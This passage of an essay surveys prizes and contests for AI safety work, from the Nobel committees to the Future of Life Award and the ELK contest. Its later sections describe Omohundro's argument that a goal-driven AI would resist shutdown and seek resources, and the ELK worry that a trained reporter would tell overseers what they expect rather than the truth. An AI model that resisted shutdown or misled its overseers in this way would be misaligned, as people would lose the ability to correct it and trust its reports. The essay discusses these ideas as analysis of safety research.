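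In 2017 the committee went back to the text of Nobel's will. In *Award ceremony speech*, Reiss-Andersen (2017) said that the will contains three criteria and that ICAN met all of them. The campaign worked for disarmament, served fraternity by supporting a pledge against nuclear weapons that 127 states had joined, and helped bring about United Nations negotiations that she considered the modern equivalent of a peace congress. Those negotiations ended on 7 July, when 122 states adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons, and the prize followed within three months. In its *Press release* (2017), the Norwegian Nobel Committee admitted that no nuclear-armed state supported the ban and that it would not by itself eliminate a single weapon.

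In its *Announcement* (2024), the Norwegian Nobel Committee awarded the prize to Nihon Hidankyo, an organisation of atomic bomb survivors formed in 1956. It called the award "securely anchored in Alfred Nobel's will" but named no clause, and by then it could rely on its own previous prizes for disarmament, which it mentioned instead. It credited the survivors with helping to establish the "nuclear taboo", the widespread belief that using nuclear weapons is morally unacceptable.

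The committee first honoured work against nuclear weapons in 1959, only 14 years after Hiroshima, when it gave the prize to the British politician Philip Noel-Baker. The long waits in the table therefore do not mean that it needs decades to notice a danger. Frydnes (2024), in *Award ceremony speech*, counted thirteen prizes for work against nuclear weapons, and the committee keeps returning to the subject because the weapons still exist.

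A bigger obstacle for AI safety is that all the nuclear prizes came after two bombs had killed more than 100,000 people. Only the climate prize was mainly about future harm, and even then Mjøs could point to melting ice and flooded land.

### Which safety work would fit

Technical alignment research is the worst fit for the Peace Prize. A better alignment method does not directly improve relations between countries or shrink their armies. The Oslo committee would also have to decide whether the method works. It declined to judge disarmament plans, so it would probably not want to judge machine-learning papers either.

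The IPCC won for scientific work, but that work consists of assessing climate science for governments, which help review its reports. Mjøs stressed that its second report had laid much of the foundation for the Kyoto agreement on emissions. A group whose similar assessments of AI risks led to an agreement would have a much better claim to the Peace Prize than the inventor of a safety technique. Mjøs suggested that other fields should consider copying the IPCC's procedures, though his examples were biodiversity, deserts and overfishing.

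Public warnings fit better, since the committee rewarded them in 1985, 2007 and 2024. A campaign against giving AI control of nuclear weapons, or against weapons that choose their own targets, concerns arms and would need no new interpretation of the will. But many AI safety researchers worry about companies losing control of a civilian system. Supporters of a prize for that warning would need to rely on the broad idea of human security from 2007. They could also quote the Norwegian Nobel Committee's *Press release* (2007), which called for action before climate change "moves beyond man's control".

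The comparison with climate change is weaker on scientific agreement. Mjøs could say that more and more scientists were reaching ever closer agreement about the consequences of warming, but AI researchers have no such consensus. Even Hinton, in *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), called people "crazy" if they were sure either that AI would take over or that everything would be fine. The disagreement would not rule out a prize, because the 2007 award invoked the precautionary principle, which holds that a serious danger can justify action before the evidence is complete. But it would make the choice much more controversial, and the committee could easily appear to have taken sides in a scientific dispute.

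Agreements between states fit the Peace Prize best. A treaty on military AI could meet all three of Nobel's criteria as Reiss-Andersen applied them to ICAN, because it would limit arms, require cooperation between nations, and come out of something like a peace congress. A treaty restricting civilian AI systems would not limit arms in the ordinary sense, but it could still meet the other two criteria. The committee could award the prize before a treaty worked, or even before the most powerful countries joined.

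The most likely winner of a Peace Prize for AI safety is therefore a diplomat or a campaigning organisation. Researchers could share the prize if they helped bring countries together, as Rotblat did.

Some nominators disclose their choices. For the 2026 prize, *2026 Nobel Peace Prize* lists Une Bastholm's nomination of UNRWA, the United Nations agency for Palestinian refugees, and Joel Ystebø's nomination of Yad Vashem, the Holocaust memorial institution in Jerusalem. Neither nomination concerned AI. Somebody may already have privately nominated an AI safety group, but the committee will not confirm or deny it because the Nobel statutes keep nominations closed for at least 50 years. A public nomination would be weak evidence that the committee had seriously considered the idea, because it would show only that one qualified person liked it.

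The committee gave the 2026 prize to Navi Pillay, a South African jurist and former United Nations human rights chief, for promoting international law. Rules between states are also the best chance for AI safety, though the award was not about AI. CityNews reported that President Donald Trump railed against the decision, and that his administration imposed sweeping sanctions on the International Criminal Court hours after the announcement. The American response shows that a powerful government can disregard the prize.

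### Hinton and Hopfield

A scientist who already has a Nobel Prize can also use it to campaign. Linus Pauling, a chemistry laureate, campaigned against nuclear testing and went on to win the 1962 Peace Prize. Hinton has used his physics prize to talk about the dangers of AI.

Hinton had about two minutes to speak at the Nobel banquet in Stockholm. He began *Banquet speech* (Hinton, 2024) with the benefits of AI, saying that intelligent assistants would raise productivity in almost every industry and that this would be wonderful if everyone shared the gains. Most of the speech was about risks. He said AI was already creating divisive echo chambers, helping authoritarian governments with surveillance and helping criminals with phishing. He added that people might soon use it to make new viruses, as well as weapons that decide for themselves whom to kill. He ended with the possibility of digital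 beings more intelligent than people. "We have no idea whether we can stay in control," he said, calling for urgent research on how to prevent such beings from wanting to take over. He did not trust companies that pursue short-term profits to make safety their top priority.

In the interview, recorded four days before the banquet, he gave a 50% chance that AI would become smarter than people within about four to 19 years. The only good example he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother, which he said had taken a lot of evolution to produce. He also thought it "crazy" that companies were releasing the weights of large models, because anyone can then retrain the models for harmful purposes.

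Hinton wished he had worried about all this sooner, but he did not regret his research. Deschamps (2024), reporting for The Canadian Press, quoted him as saying that he would do it again in the same circumstances.

After the announcement, Hinton hoped the prize would make him "more credible", Futurism reported. By December he was sure it would be "useful when I talk about AI risks", according to the University of Toronto's *As his public stature grows* (2024). He was also more famous; strangers asked him for selfies, and a flight attendant announced over the intercom that he was on board. He had also been invited to a webinar with Peace Prize laureates on whether AI should decide when to launch nuclear weapons. He considered letting AI decide a bad idea.

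Hinton gave his share of the prize money to causes other than AI safety. Half went to an organisation that trains people in Indigenous communities in Canada to produce safe drinking water. The other half funded a new prize for young researchers with unconventional theories of the brain. It is named after Terrence Sejnowski, who worked with Hinton on the Boltzmann machine.

In March 2023, before he won the physics prize, Hopfield signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems until developers could make them safe. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology, organised the letter, and its director mentioned that Hopfield had signed it when he congratulated the laureates (Aguirre, 2024, *FLI Statement on Nobel Prize Winners*). Gizmodo's *Nobel Prize Goes to ‘Godfathers of AI’ Who Now Fear Their Work* reported that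 both physics laureates thought progress in AI needed to be constrained.

### The laureates' assemblies

Nobel laureates have also issued warnings as a group. In 2025 an assembly of laureates in Chicago discussed how to prevent nuclear war and asked all states to talk more about the scientific, legal and military implications of AI. From 14 to 16 July 2026, more than 200 people met at Castel Gandolfo, the traditional papal summer retreat, for an assembly on both AI and nuclear war. They included Nobel laureates in peace, medicine, economics and physics, AI experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, specialists in nuclear weapons, and religious leaders, according to *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026).

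They adopted a statement known as the Rome Declaration. Its main demands were:

- an international treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems, so that people keep meaningful control
- measures to prevent AI systems from improving themselves fully automatically unless people can monitor and, if necessary, stop them
- AI development that respects international law and human rights
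- an end to the expansion of nuclear arsenals, and new negotiations on arms control

The preamble to the declaration in the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026) compares the present with the years when scientists were first developing nuclear weapons. The signatories write that the world had a chance then to avoid living in permanent fear, and that "we failed".

The treaty on nuclear launch systems would be a natural subject for a Peace Prize. The demand about self-improving AI is harder to connect with nuclear weapons, and a prize in medicine or economics gives its holder no special knowledge of such AI. Brian Schmidt, a 2011 physics laureate, said that bringing the different groups together at these meetings had "clarified the risk". Nikita Gryazin, a fellow at the European Leadership Network, called the declaration a useful starting point but said its practical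 value would depend on whether governments turned its principles into rules.

### Did the 2024 prizes help the case for safety?

Two advocacy groups welcomed the 2024 physics prize as a boost for AI safety. Aguirre considered the laureates' warnings as important as their science. Jason Green-Lowe, who directed the Center for AI Policy in Washington, said that Hinton's award should be a "clarion call" for elected officials to pass safety laws immediately. The center's *CAIP Congratulates AI Safety Advocate on Winning the 2024 Nobel Prize* (2024) also listed measures Hinton had supported, such as a registry of large AI systems, a duty for companies to report dangerous behaviour, and legal protection for whistleblowers. Both groups had an obvious interest in presenting the award this way. The Academy had not endorsed Hinton's views on regulation.

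Y Cooper, a mathematician at the University of Notre Dame who studies how deep learning works, was much less pleased. In *This Year’s Nobel Prizes Are a Warning about AI*, published in Scientific American, Cooper argues that the committees gave science prizes in the early 20th century for discoveries about the atom that made nuclear weapons possible, then decades later gave a Peace Prize to people trying to undo the damage. AI researchers won the science prizes in 2024, and Cooper fears that a later committee will have to honour people for repairing the harm their work causes.

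Cooper proposes honouring different people. Most scientists care about their legacy, so prizes for AI researchers are a "powerful incentive" for others to follow them. Cooper would rather celebrate Rotblat, the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project after the German threat had gone, and Lise Meitner, who refused to join it. Cooper's modern examples include Ed Newton-Rex, who resigned from the company Stability AI because it trained its models on copyrighted work without paying, and Meredith Whittaker, who spoke up for Google workers opposed to a military drone contract that the company then dropped.

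The history is less tidy than Cooper suggests. The Norwegian committee had been giving prizes for work against nuclear weapons since 1959, so the gap is shorter than it looks if one counts from the atomic physicists to Nihon Hidankyo. The physics and peace prizes also come from separate institutions, and the Swedish Academy of Sciences could not have given Meitner a physics prize for turning down a job. Any prize for the people Cooper admires would have to come from the Norwegian committee, whose reading of peace might cover Whittaker's protest against military work but hardly a dispute over copyright.

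Cooper is right about the order, though. The Academy honoured work on neural networks in 2024, and the committee in Oslo has not yet honoured anyone for making AI safer. The 2024 award gave Hinton a bigger audience for his warnings, but it may also have made the research he was warning about more attractive to ambitious young scientists. Neither Cooper nor the advocacy groups offer any measure of which effect is larger.

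### What the warnings have changed

It is hard to show that warnings like these change policy, even in the nuclear case, which has decades of history to examine. Sejersted said that Pugwash had "probably" played a part in the 1963 test ban treaty, the 1968 non-proliferation treaty, and the 1972 agreements on strategic arms and biological weapons, but he was presenting the prize and had reason to be generous. Frydnes was gloomier in 2024, saying that none of the nine nuclear-armed states appeared interested in disarmament. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and the taboo against doing so may be the campaigners' greatest success. But supporters of deterrence credit the fear of retaliation. Reiss-Andersen called the evidence for their view highly debatable, and the evidence for the taboo is too.

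Hinton's record on AI policy is too short to show much about the prize's influence. He had supported a California bill that would have made large technology companies liable if their models caused catastrophic harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it before the Nobel announcement, so the prize could not have affected that decision. Later, Hinton and several other Nobel laureates backed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign for binding international limits on dangerous uses of AI. The campaign's deadline for those limits was 2026, according to CADE's *Global initiative calls for binding AI red lines by 2026*. In July 2026, the laureates at Castel Gandolfo were still asking for a treaty.

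More encouraging signs soon followed. On 29 July 2026 more than 1,300 AI developers and company leaders warned that they "could be close to automating AI research", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace. In late September Aguirre's institute responded to a joint statement by heads of state on controlling advanced AI models. It also reported that ministers and United Nations officials wanted negotiations on an autonomous weapons treaty to begin that November.

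None of this can be confidently traced to the laureates. Clarke reports that the developers' appeal came shortly after the assembly but does not claim that one led to the other. The developers gave a different reason for their alarm: their own systems might soon be able to do AI research.

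## The Future of Life Award and the argument for honouring prevention

Hinton gained his larger audience from a prize for research that made AI systems more capable. The Future of Life Institute, the think tank whose 2023 letter Hopfield signed, runs a prize for people who helped prevent disasters. In 2024 it honoured three scholars for early work on computer ethics and AI safety. The main argument for such a recognition prize is that preventing harm earns people too little money and reputation, so too few people do it.

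### Why prevention may be under-rewarded

Safety work benefits many people who never pay for it. Suppose a company could spend $10 million on a safety method that would reduce the expected damage from its AI system by $1 billion worldwide. If only 0.5% of that damage would fall on the company, it would spend $10 million to save itself $5 million. It has no financial reason to go ahead, although the world would be $990 million better off.

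The figures are invented, but the reasoning is standard economics and also applies to vaccines. The size of the gap is harder to estimate for AI. Companies already pay for safety that their customers notice, because a chatbot that gives dangerous advice loses sales. The argument is strongest for rare catastrophes, where most of the victims would be outsiders.

Successful prevention is also often hard to see. A surgeon can point to a living patient, but someone who prevents a war or an accident has no visible result to show. Some prevention does have visible results, such as the disappearance of smallpox.

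Capability research, by contrast, attracts both buyers and prizes, and this is the best-supported part of the argument. Zvi's blog post *AI #195* reported late in 2026 that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public for the first time. Hinton alone has won three major prizes for capability research, as GZERO Media's *AI pioneers share prestigious engineering prize* (2025) noted. King Charles III presented one of them, the Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering, at St James's Palace, according to Stanford University's *Fei-Fei Li wins Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering* (2025), whereas the Future of Life Institute celebrated its 2024 winners at a private event in San Francisco. Even so, Lynn Gladden, who chaired the engineering prize's judges, said that the engineering behind machine learning "remains largely unrecognized", so people who honour capability research complain of neglect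 too.

The argument also relies on Cooper's assumption that people choose careers that bring status. Ambitious students probably notice who becomes famous, but they also care about salaries, job openings and whether the problems interest them. Only studies of what researchers do after a prize can separate these influences. In *Future of Life Award*, the Future of Life Institute's staff mostly give other reasons for the prize. Meia Chita-Tegmark describes it as a way of giving thanks, and Emilia Javorsky says the winners' stories show that one person can change history. Gratitude is a good reason to honour somebody even if nobody changes careers as a result.

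Even if every step is correct, the argument doesn't show that a prize is the best remedy. A government could fund safety research directly, or make AI companies pay for all the damage they cause. Full liability would give the company in the example a reason to spend the $10 million, which a medal would not. But a private donor can start a recognition prize cheaply and without a new law.

### From a Soviet submarine to computer ethics

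The award first went to Vasili Arkhipov, an officer on a nuclear-armed Soviet submarine during the Cuban Missile Crisis. On 27 October 1962 the captain, who thought that American forces were attacking, wanted to fire a nuclear weapon at the ships above. Arkhipov had the power to veto the launch and used it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Future Of Life Award 2017* (2017). He died in 1998. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, presented the award and $50,000 to Arkhipov's daughter, Elena, and grandson in London, 55 years after the event. Elena said that her father had never considered his actions heroic.

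The second award, to Stanislav Petrov, was also posthumous. In 1983 he was on duty when the Soviet early-warning system reported an American missile attack, and he judged it a false alarm. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *A posthumous honor for the man who saved the world* (2018) reported that the mathematician Hannah Fry applied his example to AI at the ceremony, saying that as algorithms take over more decisions, it is sometimes crucial to keep a person involved. In 2017 Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and the institute, had said that he expected this century to bring technologies even more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and that the world would "badly need more people like Arkhipov".

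The later awards covered a wider range of dangers:

| Year | Winners | Achievement |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Vasili Arkhipov | Refusing to approve a nuclear launch |
| 2018 | Stanislav Petrov | Overriding a false missile warning |
| 2019 | Matthew Meselson | Campaigning for the 1972 ban on biological weapons |
| 2020 | William Foege and Viktor Zhdanov | Helping to eradicate smallpox |
| 2021 | Stephen Andersen, Joseph Farman and Susan Solomon | Contributing to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer |
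| 2022 | John Birks, Paul Crutzen, Jeannie Peterson, Alan Robock, Carl Sagan, Georgiy Stenchikov, Brian Toon and Richard Turco | Discovering and publicising nuclear winter, the severe cooling that smoke from a nuclear war could cause |
| 2023 | Edward Hume, Lawrence Lasker, Nicholas Meyer, Walter Parkes and Brandon Stoddard | Making *WarGames* and *The Day After*, two films about nuclear war |
| 2024 | Batya Friedman, James Moor and Steve Omohundro | Laying the foundations of computer ethics and AI safety |

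The smallpox award honoured an application of science, which Storch had placed outside the Nobel science prizes.

Tallinn pays for the prizes, which are $50,000 per winner. At that rate, the 24 winners have received $1.2 million in total, about the value of one Nobel Prize in 2026. Each award is less than the $80,000 a year that the institute offers its postdoctoral fellows (Future of Life Institute, *Wrapping up 2025*, 2025). The money therefore can't support much research, so any effect on the field has to come from the publicity.

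Unlike the Nobel Prizes, the Future of Life Award accepts nominations from anyone, through an online form. The nominator has up to 2,000 words to explain how the candidate helped save thousands or millions of lives, or otherwise made the present dramatically better. If the candidate wins, the Future of Life Institute pays the nominator $3,000. The institute's call for nominations, *Future Of Life Award*, does not name a jury.

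The award is meant for people who received little recognition at the time of their achievement, but the institute applies this condition loosely. Sagan was already one of America's most famous scientists when he warned about nuclear winter.

In late 2024, the Future of Life Institute (2024) said in its newsletter that it presents the award every year. As of August 2026, the most recent winners on its list were still those from 2024.

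### What the 2024 winners contributed

James Moor, a professor at Dartmouth College, received the award posthumously. In his 1985 article *What Is Computer Ethics?* he argued that computers raise unusual moral problems because they are "logically malleable". A programmer can make the same machine do any task that people can describe as inputs, outputs and logical steps between them. Computers therefore keep letting people do new things before anyone has made rules about them, which Moor called a policy vacuum. People may have to agree on what they are dealing with before they can write a rule. A law on copying software, for example, depends on whether a program is property or an idea that nobody can own. A recent example of a policy vacuum is the uncertainty over who should receive a Millennium Prize for a proof written by an AI model.

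Batya Friedman, of the University of Washington, founded value sensitive design, a method for taking human values into account while designing a technology. Designers begin by asking whom a system will affect, including people who will never use it, and what matters to them. Doctors and nurses use a hospital's record system, for instance, but patients' privacy depends on it. The designers then study the people affected and check which technical features help or harm those values. Faster access to records may help doctors but weaken privacy. The method reveals such conflicts early, though the designers still have to choose between the values.

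Steve Omohundro's contribution is the closest of the three to current worries about AI. The Future of Life Institute's *Future Of Life Award 2024* (2024) praises his work on the "fundamental drives" of AI systems but does not explain the argument, which he published in 2008. He imagined a robot whose only goal is to win at chess, and argued that it would have reasons to do things nobody programmed it to want. It would have a reason to stop people from switching it off or changing its goal, because either would make it win fewer games. It would also have a reason to acquire resources, because more computing power would help it find better moves.

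The same reasoning applies to a robot that makes paper clips or proves theorems. Omohundro concluded that systems with very different goals will tend to seek resources and protect themselves unless their designers counteract this. He assumed a system that pursues a goal consistently and understands how its actions affect its future. He did not show that every AI system is like this, or how strong the tendencies would be in one that is.

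### Russell and the AAAI award

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has proposed a way to remove the chess robot's reason to resist. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, gave him its 2025 award for AI that benefits humanity. AAAI (2025) cited his "leadership in creating the field of AI safety" and his theoretical work on what he calls provably beneficial AI.

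Most AI research since the 1950s has assumed that a system has a fixed objective. Russell wants designers to build a system whose only objective is to further people's interests, but which is uncertain about what those interests are. He calls this an assistance game.

An off switch shows why the uncertainty matters. Suppose a system estimates that a possible action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the person it serves and a 40% chance of being worth −10. The person knows which is true and can switch the system off.

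| Choice | If the action is good (60%) | If the action is bad (40%) | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once and ignore the person | +10 | −10 | +2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Let the person decide | +10 | 0 | **+6** |

The system does best by letting the person control the switch, because the person will use it only when the action is bad. If the system were certain that the action was good, it would gain nothing from letting the person decide. The advantage also shrinks if the person makes mistakes: when they choose wrongly 40% of the time, letting them decide is worth only +2, the same as acting at once. Russell's results are proofs about a mathematical game with stated assumptions, and engineers would still have to build a system that behaves like the one in the game.

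His award is an exception, since most AAAI prizes have gone to useful applications of AI. Regina Barzilay won the first, for 2021, for using machine learning to detect breast cancer and find new drugs. Tuomas Sandholm won in 2023 for software that matches organ donors with patients, and Milind Tambe in 2024 for work on public safety, conservation and health. Cynthia Rudin, the 2022 winner, worked on something closer to safety, AI systems whose reasoning people can follow. AAAI (2025) gave the 2026 award to Shakir Mohamed of Google DeepMind for helping communities around the world shape how AI is used. His research includes forecasting weather and predicting organ damage.

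Squirrel AI, an online education company, funds the AAAI award. It provided $1 million for Barzilay, and MIT News quoted the chair of the awards committee comparing the sum with the Nobel Prize and the Turing Award. AAAI announced another $1 million for Rudin but only $25,000 for the 2023 winner. The award has remained at $25,000 for Russell and Mohamed, half the size of the Future of Life Award.

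The nomination rules for AAAI's *AI for Humanity Award* put prevention at a disadvantage. AAAI warns that if a project has had limited impact so far, a nomination is "likely to be premature". A better cancer test can produce results within a few years, but a method for controlling very advanced AI may have no visible impact until someone builds such a system. Russell could win because the judges could see the research field he had helped to create.

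### Other honours in 2025 and 2026

At least two other organisations have recently created or given honours specifically for AI safety. In December 2025 the Lifeboat Foundation (2025), a nonprofit concerned with threats to human survival, gave its annual Guardian Award to the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The award goes to a scientist or public figure who has warned of future dangers and encouraged measures against them. Yampolskiy is known for research on containing AI systems and the limits of controlling them, and the foundation credits him with coining the term "AI safety" in 2011.

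ALTER Israel (2025), together with the Israeli Association for Artificial Intelligence, announced a yearly prize for AI safety research done in Israel. Three academic advisers, including the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, do the final review of the papers. This prize suits the argument about careers better than the Future of Life Award because it can reach researchers while they are still deciding what to work on.

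Some other awards honour work related to AI safety without using the term. The 2026 Right Livelihood Award went to the AI researcher Timnit Gebru, among others, "for challenging concentrated power in artificial intelligence". Boston 25 News' *Right Livelihood Award honors women taking on autocrats, discrimination and unchecked AI* says the organisers also praised her for exposing harms AI systems already cause. Gebru has criticised people who focus on hypothetical superintelligent machines, which are Yampolskiy's main concern. A jury for a general AI safety prize would have to decide which of these dangers the prize covered.

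### Proving that nothing happened

Critics of prizes for prevention can object that nobody knows what would have happened otherwise. In its account of Arkhipov, the institute says in one place that he "single-handedly prevented nuclear war" and in another that he "potentially saved billions of lives". The stronger claim has some expert support. Thomas Blanton, the director of the National Security Archive, an American research organisation, said in 2002 that Arkhipov "saved the world", according to the EA Forum's *Vasili Arkhipov*.

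Arkhipov's refusal prevented a nuclear war only if the captain would have fired with his agreement, the United States would have replied with nuclear weapons, and the fighting would have grown into a general war. Nobody knows how likely these steps were, but if each had a 50% chance once the previous one had happened, his refusal removed a 12.5% risk of nuclear war. That would easily deserve $50,000, so the institute can justify the award without claiming that he certainly prevented a war.

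The difficulty also depends on the kind of disaster. Smallpox was killing people before the campaign against it and stopped afterwards, so the benefit is fairly easy to estimate. The ozone treaty dealt with damage that scientists could measure. AI safety researchers are mostly trying to prevent events that have never occurred. Their cases are more like Arkhipov's, except that there is no decision on a known date to examine.

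Supporters can reply that judges should assess the quality of the work, not whether it prevented a disaster. A mathematician can check Russell's proofs, and a philosopher can look for gaps in Omohundro's argument, without knowing whether either man has saved anyone. This is a good answer for research, but it changes the reason for the prize, which would then reward good science about risk, as an ordinary scientific award could.

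Warnings are harder for a prize jury to judge. The 2026 Miwon Peace Prize, from a South Korean university system, went to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, whose Doomsday Clock takes account of nuclear weapons, climate change and AI. The selection committee's chair, Irina Bokova, said it had looked for "a voice that speaks before the crisis becomes irreversible", according to The Korea Times' *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists wins Miwon Peace Prize* (2026). If no crisis follows such a warning, people may have listened to it, or it may have been wrong. A jury that honours warnings early will sometimes honour mistaken ones.

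### An award from a campaigning organisation

The Future of Life Institute is not a neutral judge of AI safety. Its *2024 Annual Report* (2026) credits the institute's "outreach and advocacy" with concrete results and says the institute helped to shape the European Union's AI law. After the US Senate elections of November 2026, Kleinman, the institute's head of US policy, declared in *Statement* (2026) that "the pro-human movement is winning". A sceptic could reasonably see the award as another part of its campaign.

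The institute also pays to publicise its views and its winners. The science programme StarTalk interviewed Friedman and Omohundro in December 2024, and the notes to the episode, *The Ethics of AI with Batya Friedman & Steve Omohundro* (2024), acknowledge the institute's support. A year later the institute gave more than $100,000 in prizes to artists, game designers and writers in a contest that required entries to depict an essay by its executive director, Anthony Aguirre.

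The Future of Life Award's record is better than this objection suggests. Hardly anyone disputes the value of eradicating smallpox, and people can admire Arkhipov without wanting to regulate AI. Moor and Friedman built their reputations in computer ethics and design, and they deserve credit for that work whether or not they shared the institute's fear of superintelligent machines. The objection applies more to Omohundro, whose argument supports the institute's central concern.

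Russell signed the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter calling for a pause, so he too shares many of its views. But the society that honoured him represents AI researchers in general and has also rewarded people who build applications, so its approval is harder to dismiss as campaigning. The institute could gain some of the same credibility by naming independent judges and publishing their reasons. Tallinn could keep paying for the prizes without the institute choosing who receives them.

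### When safety work makes AI more capable

A safety prize may also reward research that speeds up the development it is meant to make safer. For example, AAAI says that Russell's solution borrows from inverse reinforcement learning, which he had introduced earlier. A system that uses this method watches a person's behaviour and works out what that person seems to be trying to achieve, instead of learning from rewards. This may help the system respect people's wishes, but it also helps engineers teach a robot a task whose goal they cannot easily write down, which companies want to do for commercial reasons.

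Supporters of safety prizes don't have to exclude all such work, because a profitable method can still reduce the risk of a disaster. But judges can apply the argument from under-rewarded prevention by asking whether anybody would have paid for the work anyway. A technique that makes a chatbot both safer and more popular needs a prize less than one that only makes it safer.

Omohundro's paper passes this test easily, since no company could have sold it. Even so, warnings can have unintended commercial effects. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic cited the dangers of AI as a reason for starting their companies, which went on to build some of the most capable systems in the world. Judges of a recognition prize can at least wait to see how other people use an idea before they honour it, and Omohundro's award came 16 years after his paper.

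## Contests that paid for alignment research

The Future of Life Award honours work done years earlier. Since 2017, other groups have offered inducement prizes, announced in advance to encourage new AI safety research. Nobody can define a solution to the alignment problem as clearly as Orteig defined a flight to Paris, so the organisers asked for smaller things, such as a good idea or a revealing test. Four of these contests paid out about $640,000 in total.

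| Contest | What entrants had to produce | Money on offer | Money paid | Entries | Awards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize, 2017–2019 | Any new idea about alignment | $5,000 in the first round, later $10,000 or more | $60,000 | About 100 | 17 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge, 2022 | A way to train a model to report what it knows | $5,000 to $50,000 per winner | $274,000 | 197 | 32 prizes, 24 honourable mentions |
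| Inverse Scaling Prize, 2022–2023 | A task on which larger models do worse | Up to $250,000 | $55,000 | Over 80 | 11 |
| SafeBench, 2024–2025 | A benchmark for AI safety | $250,000 | $250,000 | Almost 100 | 8 |

### An open call for ideas

In *Announcing the AI Alignment Prize*, Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2017) offered $5,000 for new ideas on how to give future smarter-than-human AI systems the same goals as people. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, funded the prize and had the final say. Entrants had two months to publish an entry of any length online. The organisers set no test for entries to pass and said they would judge them subjectively.

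The contest drew more than 40 entries. In *Announcement: AI alignment prize winners and next round* (2018), the three organizers said this was much more than they had dared to hope for, and they raised the total to $15,000 for six winners. Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an alignment research group in Berkeley, won the first prize of $5,000 for a post on Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops working well once people start to aim for it. Garrabrant distinguished four ways this happens, all of which could affect a school that admits pupils by exam score. Some of the top scorers will merely have been lucky. Coaching in exam technique raises scores without making pupils cleverer. The link between scores and ability may hold for ordinary pupils but break down at the extremes, and some pupils will cheat.

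Garrabrant wrote that the post had been sitting in his drafts for months, about 20% finished, and that he probably wouldn't have completed it without the prize. He said the prize also got him writing publicly, which led to his later posts. By March 2018 he and David Manheim had turned the post into a formal paper. His account is good evidence that the contest produced extra research, but he already had a job in the field, as did most of the other winners. Only three of the 11 awards in the first two rounds went to people without an affiliation.

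According to LessWrong, the online forum where much of this took place, the contest's four rounds drew 40, 37, 12 and 10 entries. The odds of winning something improved from six in 40 in the first round to four in 10 in the last, so they can't explain the decline. The average payment per entry also rose, from $375 to $2,000. (The total payout is listed on the forum as $50,000, but the figures there for the four rounds add up to $60,000.) The reasons given there for the decline are a lack of prestige and the time that the contest took from its organisers. When they closed it in early 2019, one of them wrote that nobody would do good safety work just for a chance at $5,000. He thought that ten times the money would mostly attract bad entries.

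Entrants had other explanations. Some beginners had seen how polished the winning entries were and given up. Others complained that the contest rewarded work that would have been done anyway, such as the 67-page paper by Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter that won the second round. Christiano didn't mind rewarding such work, which made the contest much like a recognition prize with a deadline. He wanted people who do good alignment work to have plenty of money, and he thought excluding work that would have been done anyway would force every winner to claim that the prize had prompted theirs.

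The format worked especially well for two later winners. Alexander Turner, a student, developed his third-round entry on walks and during boring classes. He won again in the fourth round with a method for limiting an AI system's side effects by penalising actions that change how well the system could pursue a range of other goals. He stayed in the field, and in 2025 he co-wrote a paper on training models to resist flattery and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round safety training. Vanessa Kosoy thought she would probably have written up her mathematical research programme much later, or not at all, without the prize. In 2023 the Israeli group ALTER offered $50,000 for the best contribution to that programme.

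### The diamond in the vault

In January 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit Christiano had founded, asked for help with a much narrower problem, which it calls eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. The aim is to train a model to answer a plain question honestly when it knows the answer and its trainers have no way to check.

The center's example is a diamond in a guarded vault. A neural network, the predictor, forecasts what the security camera will show if the guards follow a given plan, and the owner picks a plan whose forecast shows the diamond on its pedestal. But a thief might block the camera with a screen that displays the diamond, and the forecast would still look fine. To make that forecast, the predictor may have had to work out that the thief would use a screen, so information about what really happened could be somewhere inside the network.

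A natural solution is to train a second network, the reporter, to answer questions by reading the predictor's internal state. But people can supply the right answers only for cases they understand, so training can't distinguish a direct translator, which describes what happened, from a human simulator, which describes what a person watching the video would believe.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
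|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief puts up a screen and takes it | The diamond | No | Yes |

The owner wants the direct translator. More examples of the theft don't help, because the video would fool the people labelling them, and they would write "yes". Training also tends to favour simple solutions, and imitating a person may be simpler than translating everything the predictor knows.

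In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the Alignment Research Center offered $5,000 for a training method that survived every counterexample the center had already described, even if the judges could break it with a new one. The center offered up to $50,000 for an especially promising idea that it had not considered.

Sam Marks received $20,000, the largest award listed in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. The final results credit him with the idea of requiring the reporter to be continuous. Suppose thieves try the screen trick repeatedly, taking one second to put up the screen the first time and half as long on each later attempt. If the camera takes 30 pictures a second, the sixth attempt lasts 1/32 of a second and can fall between two pictures. Hardly anything in the vault differs between the fifth and sixth attempts, so a direct translator would give almost the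 same answers for both, while a human simulator would abruptly switch from "the diamond is gone" to "the diamond is there". Trainers could penalise a reporter for jumps like that.

The judges found a counterexample to this proposal too. Trainers would have to measure how much the world had changed by looking at the predictor's internal state, and the predictor might store its knowledge as something like sentences. Adding the word "not" barely changes a sentence but can reverse its meaning, so with a predictor of this kind, the honest reporter may be the one whose answers jump after a small change in the internal state.

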